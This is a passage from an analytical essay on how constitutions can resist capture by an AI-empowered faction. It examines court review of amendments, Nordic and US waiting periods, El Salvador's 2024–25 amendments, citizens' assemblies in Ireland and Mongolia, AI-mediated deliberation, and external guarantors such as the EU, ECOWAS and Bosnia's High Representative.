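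Once the faction governs, it could use AI to choose loyal judges more reliably. Presidents have often appointed judges who later disappointed them. A model trained on a candidate's judgments, lectures and emails might predict which ones would do so. Independent votes, like the one cast in Colombia by a judge from Uribe's own list, would then become rarer. No one knows how well such predictions would hold over a nine-year term.

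### Why should judges decide?

When a court misreads an ordinary law, parliament can rewrite the law, and when it misreads the constitution, the country can amend it. If judges can annul amendments, that last remedy is gone. Critics object that a few unelected judges can then overrule almost everyone else by citing a phrase such as "basic structure" that voters never approved.

Supporters of letting courts strike down amendments have their best example in India. In 2014 Parliament passed an amendment giving politicians and other outsiders a part in choosing senior judges, with no votes against it in either house, and more than half the states ratified it. The Supreme Court annulled it in 2015 by four votes to one, holding that judicial independence was part of the constitution's basic structure, which amendments may not damage. Senior judges therefore kept their leading role in choosing new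 ones. This may well have protected the court from capture, since a faction that can't appoint judges has to persuade or frighten them. But the judges had decided a case about their own power, and Indians can lawfully reverse the decision only by adopting a new constitution or persuading the court to change its mind.

Defenders reply that a majority deserves deference because people can later vote it out, and that an amendment weakens this reason if it cancels elections or removes the limit on a popular president's terms. On this view, the Colombian judges protected later voters' choices from the choice of present voters. The reply is strongest for amendments that affect political competition and weak for those on taxes, pensions or marriage. Dixon and Landau suggest that judges should also compare a suspect amendment with the practice of other democracies before annulling it. That would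 make it harder for captured judges to present unlimited re-election as a human right.

AI strengthens both sides of this dispute. If a faction can manufacture a two-thirds majority, the size of a majority is weaker evidence of what people would have wanted after a fair contest, and there is more reason to let someone review how it was obtained. But judges can't easily tell a manufactured majority from one they merely dislike, and a faction able to manufacture a majority could probably also get its own people onto the court. A country might therefore deny judges the power to annul an amendment but let them suspend it until voters have elected a new parliament and that parliament has approved it again.

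## Whether waiting periods and repeated votes help

A constitution can impose a delay on every amendment instead of relying on judges to suspend suspicious ones. Some constitutions set a minimum time between a proposal and the vote on it. Others require parliament to vote again after an election. Several American states require approval in two legislative sessions in a row, normally with an election between them.

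The delay is meant to let persuasion fade, give opponents time to organise and allow voters to remove the people who proposed the change. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had gone after ten months. But a faction that can run a campaign once can probably run it again just before the final vote. Members who already hold seats also keep them until the next election, even if the persuasion has faded.

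### The Nordic rules

All five Nordic countries put an election between an amendment's introduction and its final approval.

| Country | Before the election | After the election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden, until April 2027 | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Sweden, from April 2027 | At least half of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
| Finland | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes cast |
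| Norway | A member submits the text, with no vote | Two-thirds |
| Denmark | Simple majority | Simple majority, then a referendum in which the yes votes also equal at least 40 percent of the electorate |
| Iceland | Simple majority, which triggers the election | Simple majority |

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass the same wording both times. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* gives the purpose as time for reflection. That time varies a great deal. In November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to new rules for dismissing parliamentary ombudsmen, which it had first passed in June 2023, according to Karpmyr's *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (2026). A week later it approved amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association, less than six months after the first vote on 20 May, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional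 amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Sweden also has a minimum waiting time. A proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, although five-sixths of the constitutional committee can waive this.

Under the old Swedish rule, a party with 175 of the 349 seats in the Riksdag could rewrite the constitution alone if it kept its majority at one election. The Riksdag first approved a stricter rule on 1 October 2025, Swedes elected a new parliament in September 2026, and the second vote followed on 4 November (the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026)). The reform passed by 284 to 61, according to Teige's *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (2026). From 1 April 2027 the final vote on an amendment will need 233 members, a threshold the reform itself met.

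All 61 no votes came from the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party. They had asked for a referendum on the change, but the Riksdag rejected the request in October 2025. A third of the members can force a referendum on a pending amendment, to be held on election day, but this has never happened, according to ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy*. Another objection, which ConstitutionNet raised while the reform was still a bill, is that the two-thirds requirement covers minor technical changes as well as the provisions that protect democracy.

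A long procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention when it ends. Brandt (2026) complains in *The severe attacks on the Swedish constitution the last week* that the Riksdag approved emergency powers and weaker protection for citizenship while the parties and the media were preoccupied with who would form the next government.

### How often the second vote stops an amendment

In the Brennan Center's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States*, the political scientist John Dinan counts 15 American states that require the legislature to approve an amendment in two sessions. Eleven require a simple majority each time, and four of these let a supermajority skip the second session. The remaining four of the 15 combine two sessions with a supermajority in at least one chamber. Nevada also requires voter approval at two consecutive elections for amendments proposed by citizens.

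Ballotpedia's *When legislative party control changes, 81% of constitutional amendments failed* counts 13 such states and tracks 132 amendments that passed in their first legislative session between 2010 and 2024.

| Party control between the sessions | Amendments | Failed in the second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| Did not change | 111 | 30 (27%) |
| All | 132 | 47 (36%) |

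The second vote therefore stopped about a third of the amendments, and was most effective when the party that had proposed them lost control. That doesn't mean voters had rejected the amendments. In Pennsylvania, six failed after Democrats won the state house in 2022. One of these, which would have helped victims of childhood sexual abuse to sue, had support from both parties, but Republicans wanted to pass it together with other amendments and Democrats wanted to pass it alone. A faction that keeps winning elections would face a failure rate closer to the 27 percent, and probably lower if it kept its own members voting together.

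Huber (2024) argues in *Strengthening State Constitutions* that harder amendment procedures would make states deliberate and keep the passions of national politics out of their constitutions. He concedes that some states kept amending frequently after adopting such procedures.

A legislature may also try to count an election that has already started as the one required between its two votes. Virginia's Democratic majority first approved a redistricting amendment in late October 2025, when early voting for the lower house was well under way, and approved it again in January 2026. Opponents argued that no election had come between the two votes. The state's supreme court later struck the amendment down, finding that Democrats had not passed it properly, according to Millard (2026), in *Democrats could win Virginia House seats without redistricting*. Virginia's legislature elects the state's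 judges, and the judge who wrote the opinion has since come up for re-election, as Kutner (2026) reports in *Judge whose opinion killed Virginia’s mid-decade redistricting effort up for reelection*.

### How El Salvador removed its delay

El Salvador's constitution used to require amendments to pass one legislature by a simple majority and the next by two-thirds. President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, followed that procedure once, to pass an amendment that removed the need to wait for the next legislature.

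| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Voters re-elect Bukele and choose a new legislature |
| End of April 2024 | The outgoing legislature approves a change to Article 248, the amendment rule |
| 1 May 2024 | The new legislature takes office |
| 29 January 2025 | The new legislature ratifies the change by 57 votes to 3 |
| 31 July 2025 | The same legislature approves and ratifies unlimited presidential re-election |

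Two different legislatures voted on Article 248, nine months apart, but voters had already chosen the second when the first one acted. Nuevas Ideas had not mentioned the plan during the campaign, according to Gressier (2025) in *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution*. In 2017 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court had ruled that the first approval of an amendment must come at least six months before the legislature's term ends. By 2024 the governing party had replaced the judges who might have enforced that ruling.

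The new Article 248 lets a single legislature amend the constitution with 45 of its 60 votes. The party told critics that three-quarters was a stricter requirement than before, but it and its allies already had 57 votes. El Salvador Now's *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution* (2025) reports that the party also said the country needed suitable tools because the world was changing so fast. Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) warned that the change drastically reduced the space for public debate.

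The July amendments took three hours and 47 minutes from start to finish, according to *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025). They let a president run again without limit, lengthened the term from five years to six and abolished the second round of presidential elections. They also cut Bukele's current term short so that the next election would be in 2027 (International IDEA, *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election*, 2025). Olmedo points out that the new Article 248 still prohibited changes to the rules on re-election. The party had broken a limit it had left in place six months earlier, and no independent court remained to object.

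If a delay rule doesn't apply to changes in the rule itself, a faction can repeal it and amend everything else the same day. El Salvador's rule did apply to itself, but it required votes by two successive legislatures without requiring an election between the votes. A stronger rule would require the first vote to take place well before an election and would bar the use of any faster procedure until voters had elected another legislature. The second condition would have delayed the July amendments until after the 2027 election.

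Bukele's party might well have won that election and passed the amendments anyway. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in the president. But 58 percent also thought it at least somewhat likely that criticising him or the government would bring them trouble, which makes the first figure harder to interpret.

### A pause before a referendum

The political scientist David Altman wants a waiting period for citizens' initiatives because of AI. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that initiatives used to be slow because organisers had to find lawyers to draft the text and volunteers to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures, which gave everyone else time to notice. AI can draft the text in seconds and tell volunteers which doors to knock on. In his invented example, set in a European country in 2029, an AI-run campaign does in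 days what once took activists years, and wins the vote with 58 percent.

Altman would therefore require a gap between the day an initiative qualifies for the ballot and the day of the vote, and reserve it for organised public debate. This would in effect restore a delay that labour costs used to impose. He doesn't say how long the gap should be.

His example of a rushed vote is Qatar's constitutional referendum of November 2024, which replaced elections to the country's legislative council with appointments. The vote came only a few weeks after the emir announced it, and 90.6 percent voted yes. The example is odd for his purpose because the emir called the referendum himself and AI had no obvious part in the result. A waiting period helps opponents only if they are free to use it, and Qatar bans political parties, so a year's wait might not have produced an organised campaign against the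 change.

For the same reason, Altman proposes, in addition to a pause, publicly funded or independent AI tools that help journalists and civic groups check claims and explain ballot measures. Without tools like these, a faction with much better AI might use a six-month pause to keep campaigning.

### When time favours the faction

Whether a waiting period weakens a faction depends on what happens to its AI lead in the meantime. In the invented parliament, AI added 25 seats to the party's original 95, and deals supplied the last 14 of the 134 votes it needed. Suppose parliament has to approve the amendment again after an election held two years later.

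If rivals copy the party's methods and halve its lead each year, the AI will add only about 6 seats at that election, giving the party 101 in total. Even if all 14 of its allies keep their seats and vote as promised, the amendment will get 115 votes and fail.

If the lead instead grows by half each year, the AI will be worth 56 seats, and the party will have 151, enough to pass the amendment without allies. The country will have kept its old constitution for two more years, but the regional party may never get its railway because its votes will no longer be needed.

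In that second case the delay doesn't help, but it does no harm either, because without it the faction would have won immediately. Delay does harm when other parties need to amend the constitution to restrain the faction. Suppose a party backed by an AI company has 50 seats, 16 of which it owes to its AI. The other 150 members want a clause that obliges AI companies to serve all parties on equal terms, and they have enough votes to pass it today. If they must vote again after an election in two years, and the lead again grows by half each year, the company's party will by then have 34 seats of its own and 36 from its AI, for a total of 70, which is three more than it needs to block the clause.

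These growth rates are guesses, and a country writing its amendment rule can't know which of them it will face.

### When the country needs to move quickly

Waiting periods also slow down urgent amendments. If a court ruled just after a Swedish election that the constitution left automated police under one person's command, parliament would have to wait nearly four years to change the text. Ordinary law can be slow to change too. Altman notes that Chile didn't update its 1993 cybercrime law to cover phishing and digital fraud until 2022, and that the law still barely addresses manipulation by AI.

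Finland lets the same parliament pass an urgent amendment by two-thirds, without waiting for an election, if five-sixths of the votes cast declare it urgent. In 2018 parliament used this procedure to loosen the constitutional protection of private communications, so that intelligence services could intercept more of them. In the 200-member parliament, 34 members can make an amendment wait for an election. But five-sixths of El Salvador's legislature is 50 votes, and Bukele's side had 57, so the Finnish threshold would not have delayed him either.

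Sweden is making emergency action faster while leaving amendments slow. The Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)* says that, under rules taking effect in January 2027, parliament can give the government special powers in a serious peacetime crisis and revoke them at any time. Brandt explains that granting these powers takes three-quarters of those voting, but that the government may activate them itself when it clearly can't wait. In particularly urgent cases, the government can also issue rules that would normally need legislation, including some that restrict rights. It must submit these rules to parliament within a week, and they can last no more than three months. Three months of such rules might help a faction already in government, especially just before an election.

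A constitution could also let an urgent amendment take effect at once but expire after the next election unless the new parliament confirms it. Voters could then judge the amendment after seeing how it worked. Changes to elections, the courts or the amendment rule would still have to wait, because a faction could use even a temporary change in any of these to win the confirming vote.

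## Whether randomly selected citizens can guard the amendment process

A waiting period does little good unless somebody uses the time to examine the amendment. A *citizens' assembly* could do this. It is a body of ordinary people chosen by lot to study a question and vote on it. The organisers invite people or households at random, then draw the members from those who accept, usually so that the group matches the population in age, sex and region. Members hear experts, discuss the question in small groups and disband when they have finished.

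Most assemblies only advise, and a government can ignore or rewrite their recommendations. A constitution could instead require the assembly's consent for every amendment. None of the bodies described below had that power. Their record shows how randomly chosen people deliberate and what politicians do with the results, but it provides little evidence of how well such people would resist a determined faction.

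### What a random draw does to a supermajority

Suppose an amendment needs 100 votes in an assembly of 150 members, each drawn independently at random from the public. The formula used earlier for ratification by the American states then gives the chance that the amendment passes, with 150 members in place of 50 states and 100 votes in place of 38.

The table gives the results for members who vote before hearing any arguments.

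| Public support | Chance that at least 100 of 150 members agree |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 55% | 0.24% |
| 60% | 5.6% |
| 65% | 37% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 75% | 99% |

The party in the invented parliament got its 134 votes with the support of half the electorate. If the same half supported the amendment, a randomly selected assembly would approve it about once in 37,000 draws. The assembly has no districts, so the party gets no seat bonus, and it can't make deals with members before anyone knows who they are. But if the party's AI persuades 70 percent of the public, the assembly will probably approve the amendment.

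A larger assembly follows public opinion more closely. With 600 members and 400 votes needed, the chance of approval falls from 5.6 to about 0.05 percent when 60 percent of the public supports an amendment, and rises from 84 to over 96 percent when 70 percent supports it.

These figures assume that supporters and opponents are equally likely to accept an invitation. Suppose 55 percent of the public supports the amendment, but supporters are 1.5 times as likely as opponents to accept. About 65 percent of the pool are then supporters, and the chance of approval rises from 0.24 percent to about a third. A faction could encourage this imbalance by telling its followers to accept any invitation. Organisers can correct for it by matching the assembly to the last election result as well as to age and region.

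### Ireland and British Columbia

Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which began work in 2012, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, according to Democratic Audit's *The legalisation of same-sex marriage in Ireland was a triumph* (2015). In 2013 its members backed same-sex marriage by 79 to 19, as I-CONnect reported, and 62 percent of voters approved it in a referendum in May 2015. On the same day, 73 percent of voters rejected another of the Convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21.

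Politicians set the next assembly's agenda but otherwise had no part in it. The assembly spent five weekends on the constitution's ban on abortion, while the Convention had spent one on most topics (Citizens' Assembly, 2023). *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024) compares the results: 64 percent of the assembly voted for abortion without restriction, and 66 percent of voters approved the amendment that allowed it in 2018. Both figures are just short of two-thirds, so a gatekeeping assembly with that threshold could block a reform that a clear majority wants.

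In March 2024 voters rejected two amendments that had also started in an assembly. One concerned a clause about women's role in the home. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, inside and outside the home. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and 73.9 percent of voters rejected it, the largest referendum defeat in Irish history according to VOA. The other amendment would have extended the definition of the family to "other durable relationships", and about 68 percent voted against it.

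Parliament passed both texts only 44 days before the vote. In a survey for the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), 38 percent of those who voted against the family amendment said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined. The commission now wants governments to publish amendments at least 16 weeks before a referendum. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) adds that the 2024 proposals were more abstract than those of 2015 and 2018, when the constitution clearly blocked a new law. Neither defeat shows that voters distrusted the assembly, because the assembly had not approved the government's wording.

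British Columbia's government promised to put the proposal of its citizens' assembly directly to voters. In 2004 the assembly, which had 160 members, voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats, so that parties win seats roughly in proportion to their support. The government required 60 percent of the vote and a majority in 60 percent of districts. In May 2005 the proposal won a majority in 97.5 percent of districts but only about 58 percent of the total vote, according to Policy Options. The threshold therefore protected the existing electoral system, which gives large parties a larger share of seats than of votes. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent supported the proposal.

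### Mongolia's required poll

Mongolia has come closest to making a random sample part of its amendment procedure. In 2016 the Mongolian People's Party won 45 percent of the vote but 85 percent of the seats, enough to meet the three-quarters threshold for amendments alone. The following February, parliament passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before it changes certain provisions on parliament, the president or the prime minister. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, meets to discuss the issues and answers the same questions again. Parliament can still reject the results.

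The first poll brought 669 people to Mongolia's capital for two days in April 2017. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017) report in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* that support for a second chamber fell from 61 to 30 percent after the discussions, while the share who thought the same parties would control both chambers rose from 43 to 59 percent. Such shared control is also the main weakness of Madison's plan for two chambers. Parliament dropped the proposal for a second chamber.

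Parliament followed the poll less closely on the presidency. Support for a single six-year presidential term fell from 61.5 to 41 percent during the poll, but parliament adopted such a term in November 2019, after two more years of consultation and bargaining. *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020) lists it among the final amendments.

Soon after the poll, the Mongolian law professor Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu objected in *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (2017) that the ruling party had chosen the themes and appointed everyone on the council in charge. The briefing booklet gave five pages, mostly favourable, to a proposed State Control Organization and only one or two to each of the other issues. Fishkin, who directs a Stanford centre that advised on the poll, and Zandanshatar, the member of parliament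 who had proposed the law, reply that the booklet set out arguments for and against every proposal side by side, and that two of the questions Odonkhuu quoted were not in the questionnaire. In their own survey, 17 percent of participants thought their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

A more basic flaw was that the requirement stood in an ordinary law. On 24 August 2022 parliament changed the law on amendment procedure, and the next day it removed a limit on how many ministers could also sit in parliament, which the Constitutional Court had just struck down. Odonkhuu gives these dates in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* The number of such ministers rose from four to thirteen, according to Ganbaatar. Parliament acted without a new national deliberative poll, since Mongolia's second was not held until February 2023, according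 to *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

Most of the 795 participants in that second poll opposed frequent amendments, but Odonkhuu writes that the authorities presented the answers as support for another one, for example by treating a wish for better representation as a wish for more members of parliament. The resulting amendment enlarged parliament from 76 to 126 seats, with 48 of them filled proportionally. As a result, the ruling party won only 68 seats in 2024 and lost the supermajority it needed to amend the constitution alone.

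Mongolia's poll law may soon be tested again. President Khurelsukh called for constitutional reform before resigning amid corruption allegations, according to Euronews' *Mongolia faces snap presidential vote as outgoing leader calls for constitutional reform* (2026).

### Hard to find, then easy to reach

A faction doesn't know which citizens to bribe or threaten until they are selected. Those citizens have no party leader to obey and no seat to lose at the next election. They also have time to hear both sides, which most voters in a referendum don't.

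Once their names are published or leaked, the assembly's 150 members are an easier target than the electorate. If 55 percent of the public supports an amendment, about 83 members will start out in favour, and the faction needs 17 more to reach two-thirds. To move the public to two-thirds in a country of five million voters, it would have to persuade nearly 600,000 people. Members have jobs, debts and relatives that the faction could use to pressure them, and no staff or lawyers to protect them. An AI could research all 150 in an afternoon, and a faction that dominated the economy might already employ some of them.

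Controlling the organisers could be even more efficient. Whoever chooses the experts and trains the moderators can influence every member at once, and whoever runs the draw can choose the members. In 2018 it emerged that a recruiter for Ireland's assembly had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. Seven is about 40% of the 17 members the faction needs.

### AI in the discussion

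Organisers may use AI to help members find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* does this. Members of a small group write down their opinions. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes and shows the group the winner. Members criticise it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

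Groups in DeepMind's 2024 experiment ended up less divided. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the finding that about 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. After the critiques, the statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. That may be welcome in a group looking for a compromise, but a faction with one or two articulate members in each group might exploit it. Whoever writes the system's instructions also has a lot of power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the same machine could be told to highlight disagreement instead of consensus.

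AI can also take part in live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though the groups already agreed so much that there was little room for improvement. The facilitators changed where the money went, cutting one charity's share by 5.5 percentage points, apparently because they kept repeating unusual suggestions. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make participation more equal.

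Donation shares differ from votes, but if a facilitator raised support in an assembly by a similar amount, from 65 to 70 percent, the chance of reaching 100 votes would rise from 37 to 84 percent. The members might well praise the facilitator as fair despite this influence.

Reflection before a discussion seems to help more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes talking to a neutral chatbot about their own reasoning, reflecting in writing without AI, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed a policy in groups of three. The chatbot groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others on an index that measures how well people justify their views and respect counterarguments. (The model behind the chatbot also did the scoring, but the researchers checked samples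 against another model and human readers.)

People who used the chatbot mostly changed their opinions while talking to it, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. If its supplier were dishonest, it could therefore influence members before they heard from one another.

### Why should 150 strangers have a veto?

Voters don't elect an assembly's members and can't vote them out. If parliament and most voters want an amendment, 51 randomly selected people could stop it. The rest of the public would have to accept the judgment of people who had heard arguments the public hadn't.

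Defenders compare the assembly to a jury, which also decides serious matters without being elected. A random sample can represent the public better than a parliament does. In Mongolia, for example, a party won 85 percent of seats with 45 percent of the vote. The assembly's members can't propose amendments or govern, so they have little power to abuse. This defense is stronger on representation than on accountability. A constitution could improve accountability by letting parliament override a refusal after the next election. The veto would then become a delay accompanied by a public explanation.

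### Making the assembly harder to capture

Mongolia's experience suggests putting the assembly into the constitution and requiring its consent to any change in its own rules. Ireland's experience suggests having the assembly vote on the final text of an amendment. Organisers could publish a numbered, anonymous list of eligible people and pick the numbers with dice in public, so that anyone could check the draw. Supporters and opponents of the amendment could each choose half the experts who advise the assembly.

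A secret ballot would make votes in a citizens' assembly harder to buy. In parliament, secret voting would also keep constituents from seeing how their representatives voted, but an assembly's members have no constituents to answer to.

The assembly could also withhold AI from half its discussion groups and compare the votes. With 75 members in each half, however, chance would often produce a gap of ten points or more, so the comparison could not reliably detect a five-point shift. Testing the tools beforehand on many more people would be better. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one method, which is to check whether talking to an AI changes people's views in the same direction as past deliberative polls did.

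Requiring approval from two assemblies, with separate organisers and AI suppliers, would force a faction to capture both. It would also make legitimate amendments harder to pass. If 70 percent of the public supported an amendment, the chance of it reaching two-thirds would fall from 84 percent with one assembly to 70 percent with two.

The assembly might not need a two-thirds rule. If Hungarians' views on Tisza's 2026 amendments had followed their party votes, with 53 percent in favour, an assembly would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of approving them by two-thirds, and Fidesz's changes would have stayed in place. With a simple majority of 76 members, the chance would have been about 74 percent. Under that same rule, a faction with two-thirds of parliament but only 45 percent public support would have had less than a 10 percent chance of winning approval.

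## Whether outside powers can protect a constitution from capture at home

A faction that controls the parliament, the courts and the organisers of any citizens' assembly faces no other check at home. It may still face an *external guarantor*, a foreign state or international body with a recognised role in protecting the country's constitutional order. A guarantor doesn't depend on the country's voters or fear its prosecutors, so the faction can't win it over the way it could a domestic court. The guarantor can withhold money, suspend the country's membership rights in an organisation, or use force.

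### Suspending a member

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other members suspend a country's rights, including its vote, but nobody can expel a member. Four-fifths of the other members can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's values, such as democracy and the rule of law. They can suspend rights only if they all agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The European Parliament must consent to either finding.

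With 27 members, the warning requires the votes of 21 of the other 26 governments. Sanctions require all 26, so a faction can avoid them with just one friendly government. If each government had an independent 90 percent chance of voting against a captured member, at least 21 would do so 96 percent of the time, but all 26 would do so only 6 percent of the time.

The European Commission started Article 7 proceedings against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started them against Hungary in 2018. The Polish and Hungarian governments each promised to veto sanctions on the other. The remaining governments held hearings for years but never voted, even on the formal warning that Article 7 allows before sanctions.

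Poland's Article 7 case ended in 2024, after a change of government. Hungary's may end the same way, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026). The EPP Group, which is the European Parliament's largest and includes Tisza, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches the EU's values. *Az Európai Parlamentben szólalkoztak össze a tiszás és a fideszes képviselők* (Karóczkai and Dózsa, 2026) reports that Tisza and Fidesz members were still arguing about Hungary's rule of law in the chamber on 24 November.

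Meanwhile, Hungary kept its power to veto some EU decisions. In early 2026, Orbán held up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine for two months by vetoing a part of the package that needed unanimity. Liboreiro (2026) reports that Hungary lifted the veto in April, during Orbán's last weeks in office.

### Withholding money

The EU had more success with a tool that no single government could veto. In December 2022 its member governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a regulation that protects the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law. The freeze required a qualified majority, which means 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the population. The EU withheld more under other schemes, and Uitz estimates that the total had reached €35 billion by the April 2026 election.

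The freeze came too late to prevent capture, since Fidesz had won its first two-thirds majority twelve years earlier. Orbán's government changed some laws on the courts in 2023, and that December the Commission released money, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported. The decision came a day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament later sued the Commission over the release.

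After the change of government, Magyar reached an agreement with the Commission in May, and in July the member governments approved a revised plan for €10 billion in recovery money, €3.5 billion of it in loans, according to Eunews (2026). By the end of August, Hungary had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation and announced that it had met every condition for that money, according to the minister's account in Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). In October the governments ended the 2022 freeze and released €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). That was €2.1 billion less than the amount frozen, and Hungary had already lost about that much by missing spending deadlines. Under the May agreement, a further €2.2 billion depended on academic freedom, according to The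 Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026).

More than three years of frozen EU funds did not make Orbán give up control of the institutions he had captured. The freeze may have contributed to his election defeat, since Magyar promised to get the money released, and Poland's government also lost an election while the EU was withholding funds. But voters in both countries had other grievances, and two elections are not enough to separate the effect of the frozen funds from that of corruption or rising prices.

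The effect after the election is clearer. The recovery money was due to expire at the end of August, and its conditions gave a willing government a list of reforms to complete by then. But Uitz notes that Hungary could arguably meet those conditions through ordinary laws. The EU could reward Tisza for repairing institutions, but Hungarian voters and a generous seat bonus gave it the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution.

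### Sending troops

Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of Cyprus when the island became independent in 1960. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, they had to consult one another about any breach. If they couldn't agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only to restore the arrangement.

The power-sharing between Greek and Turkish Cypriots broke down in 1963. In July 1974 the military rulers of Greece, a guarantor of the constitution, backed a coup against President Makarios. Britain, which had bases on the island, declined to intervene jointly with Turkey, another guarantor, and Turkey invaded alone five days after the coup. The coup government fell within days, but Turkey attacked again in August and occupied more than a third of the island, where it still has troops. The invasion left the country divided, and nobody had restored the power-sharing.

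The Gambia had a much better outcome. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 after 22 years in power, accepted the result and then rejected it. On 18 January 2017 parliament extended his term by 90 days. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, refused to accept the extension. The election's winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath the next day at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and troops led by Senegal crossed the border. The head of Gambia's small army had said his soldiers would not fight, and Jammeh left the country on 21 January.

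ECOWAS has not repeated that success. It threatened force after the 2023 coup in Niger but never used it. In 2024 Togo's parliament voted almost unanimously for a new constitution that moved executive power from the president to a new post without term limits. Faure Gnassingbé, who had been president since 2005, took the post a year later. ECOWAS sent a delegation but no troops.

### Governing by decree in Bosnia

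Bosnia's guarantors can act without invading. The 1995 peace agreement created a High Representative, a foreign diplomat who oversees the agreement's civilian side. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), the group of states that appoints this official, agreed that the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss officials. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) calls these the "Bonn powers". The High Representative can use them to override the deadlock that Bosnia's internal vetoes produce.

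Hadzovic (2026) writes in *Odlazak Nijemca koji je trajno promijenio BiH* that Christian Schmidt, who held the post from 2021 to 2026, used its powers more than anyone had in fifteen years. Just after the polls closed in the 2022 election, Schmidt changed both the election law and the constitution of one of the country's two regions. In 2025 a Bosnian court barred Milorad Dodik, president of the other region, Republika Srpska, from politics for defying Schmidt's decisions.

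The office has since lost much of its authority. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, reportedly under American pressure (Ferstl 2026, *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*). The United States wanted the Italian Antonio Zanardi Landi to succeed him, but most EU countries on the council did not (Spahic 2026, *Europe and US clash over name*). The council made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July and promised to agree on a successor by mid-July (Federalna 2026, *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH*).

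At the end of October the council still had not agreed, and Russia wanted the office closed, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026). Crishock warned the United Nations that Republika Srpska's policies could in practice break up Bosnia and Herzegovina (Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026)). An EU-led peacekeeping force remains, and the EU welcomed the Security Council's renewal of the force's mandate (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)).

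### A guarantee inside a federation

In a federation, the national government can act as guarantor for the states. Article IV of the US Constitution requires the United States to guarantee every state "a Republican Form of Government", which lawyers generally take to mean government through elections.

The Supreme Court has refused to enforce this Guarantee Clause. In the 1840s two rival governments claimed to rule Rhode Island, and in *Luther v. Borden* (1849) the court left Congress and the president to choose between them. In 1912 it declined to decide whether Oregon's referendums violated the clause, and in 2019 it repeated that such questions were not for judges.

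Congress itself used the clause in 1867, after the Civil War, when it put ten Southern states under military rule and required them to let Black men vote on new constitutions. The guarantee worked while the army was there and Congress cared about the result. After the last federal troops stopped protecting Republican governments in 1877, Southern states gradually took the vote away from most Black citizens, and Congress allowed it for decades.

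Congress also required those states to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before regaining their seats. The amendment promised equal protection of the laws, and few people today would want it undone. But a faction that controlled Congress and the army could use the same method to make states ratify a much worse one. No outside body has a similar duty to protect the American constitution from the federal government.

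### What a guarantor needs

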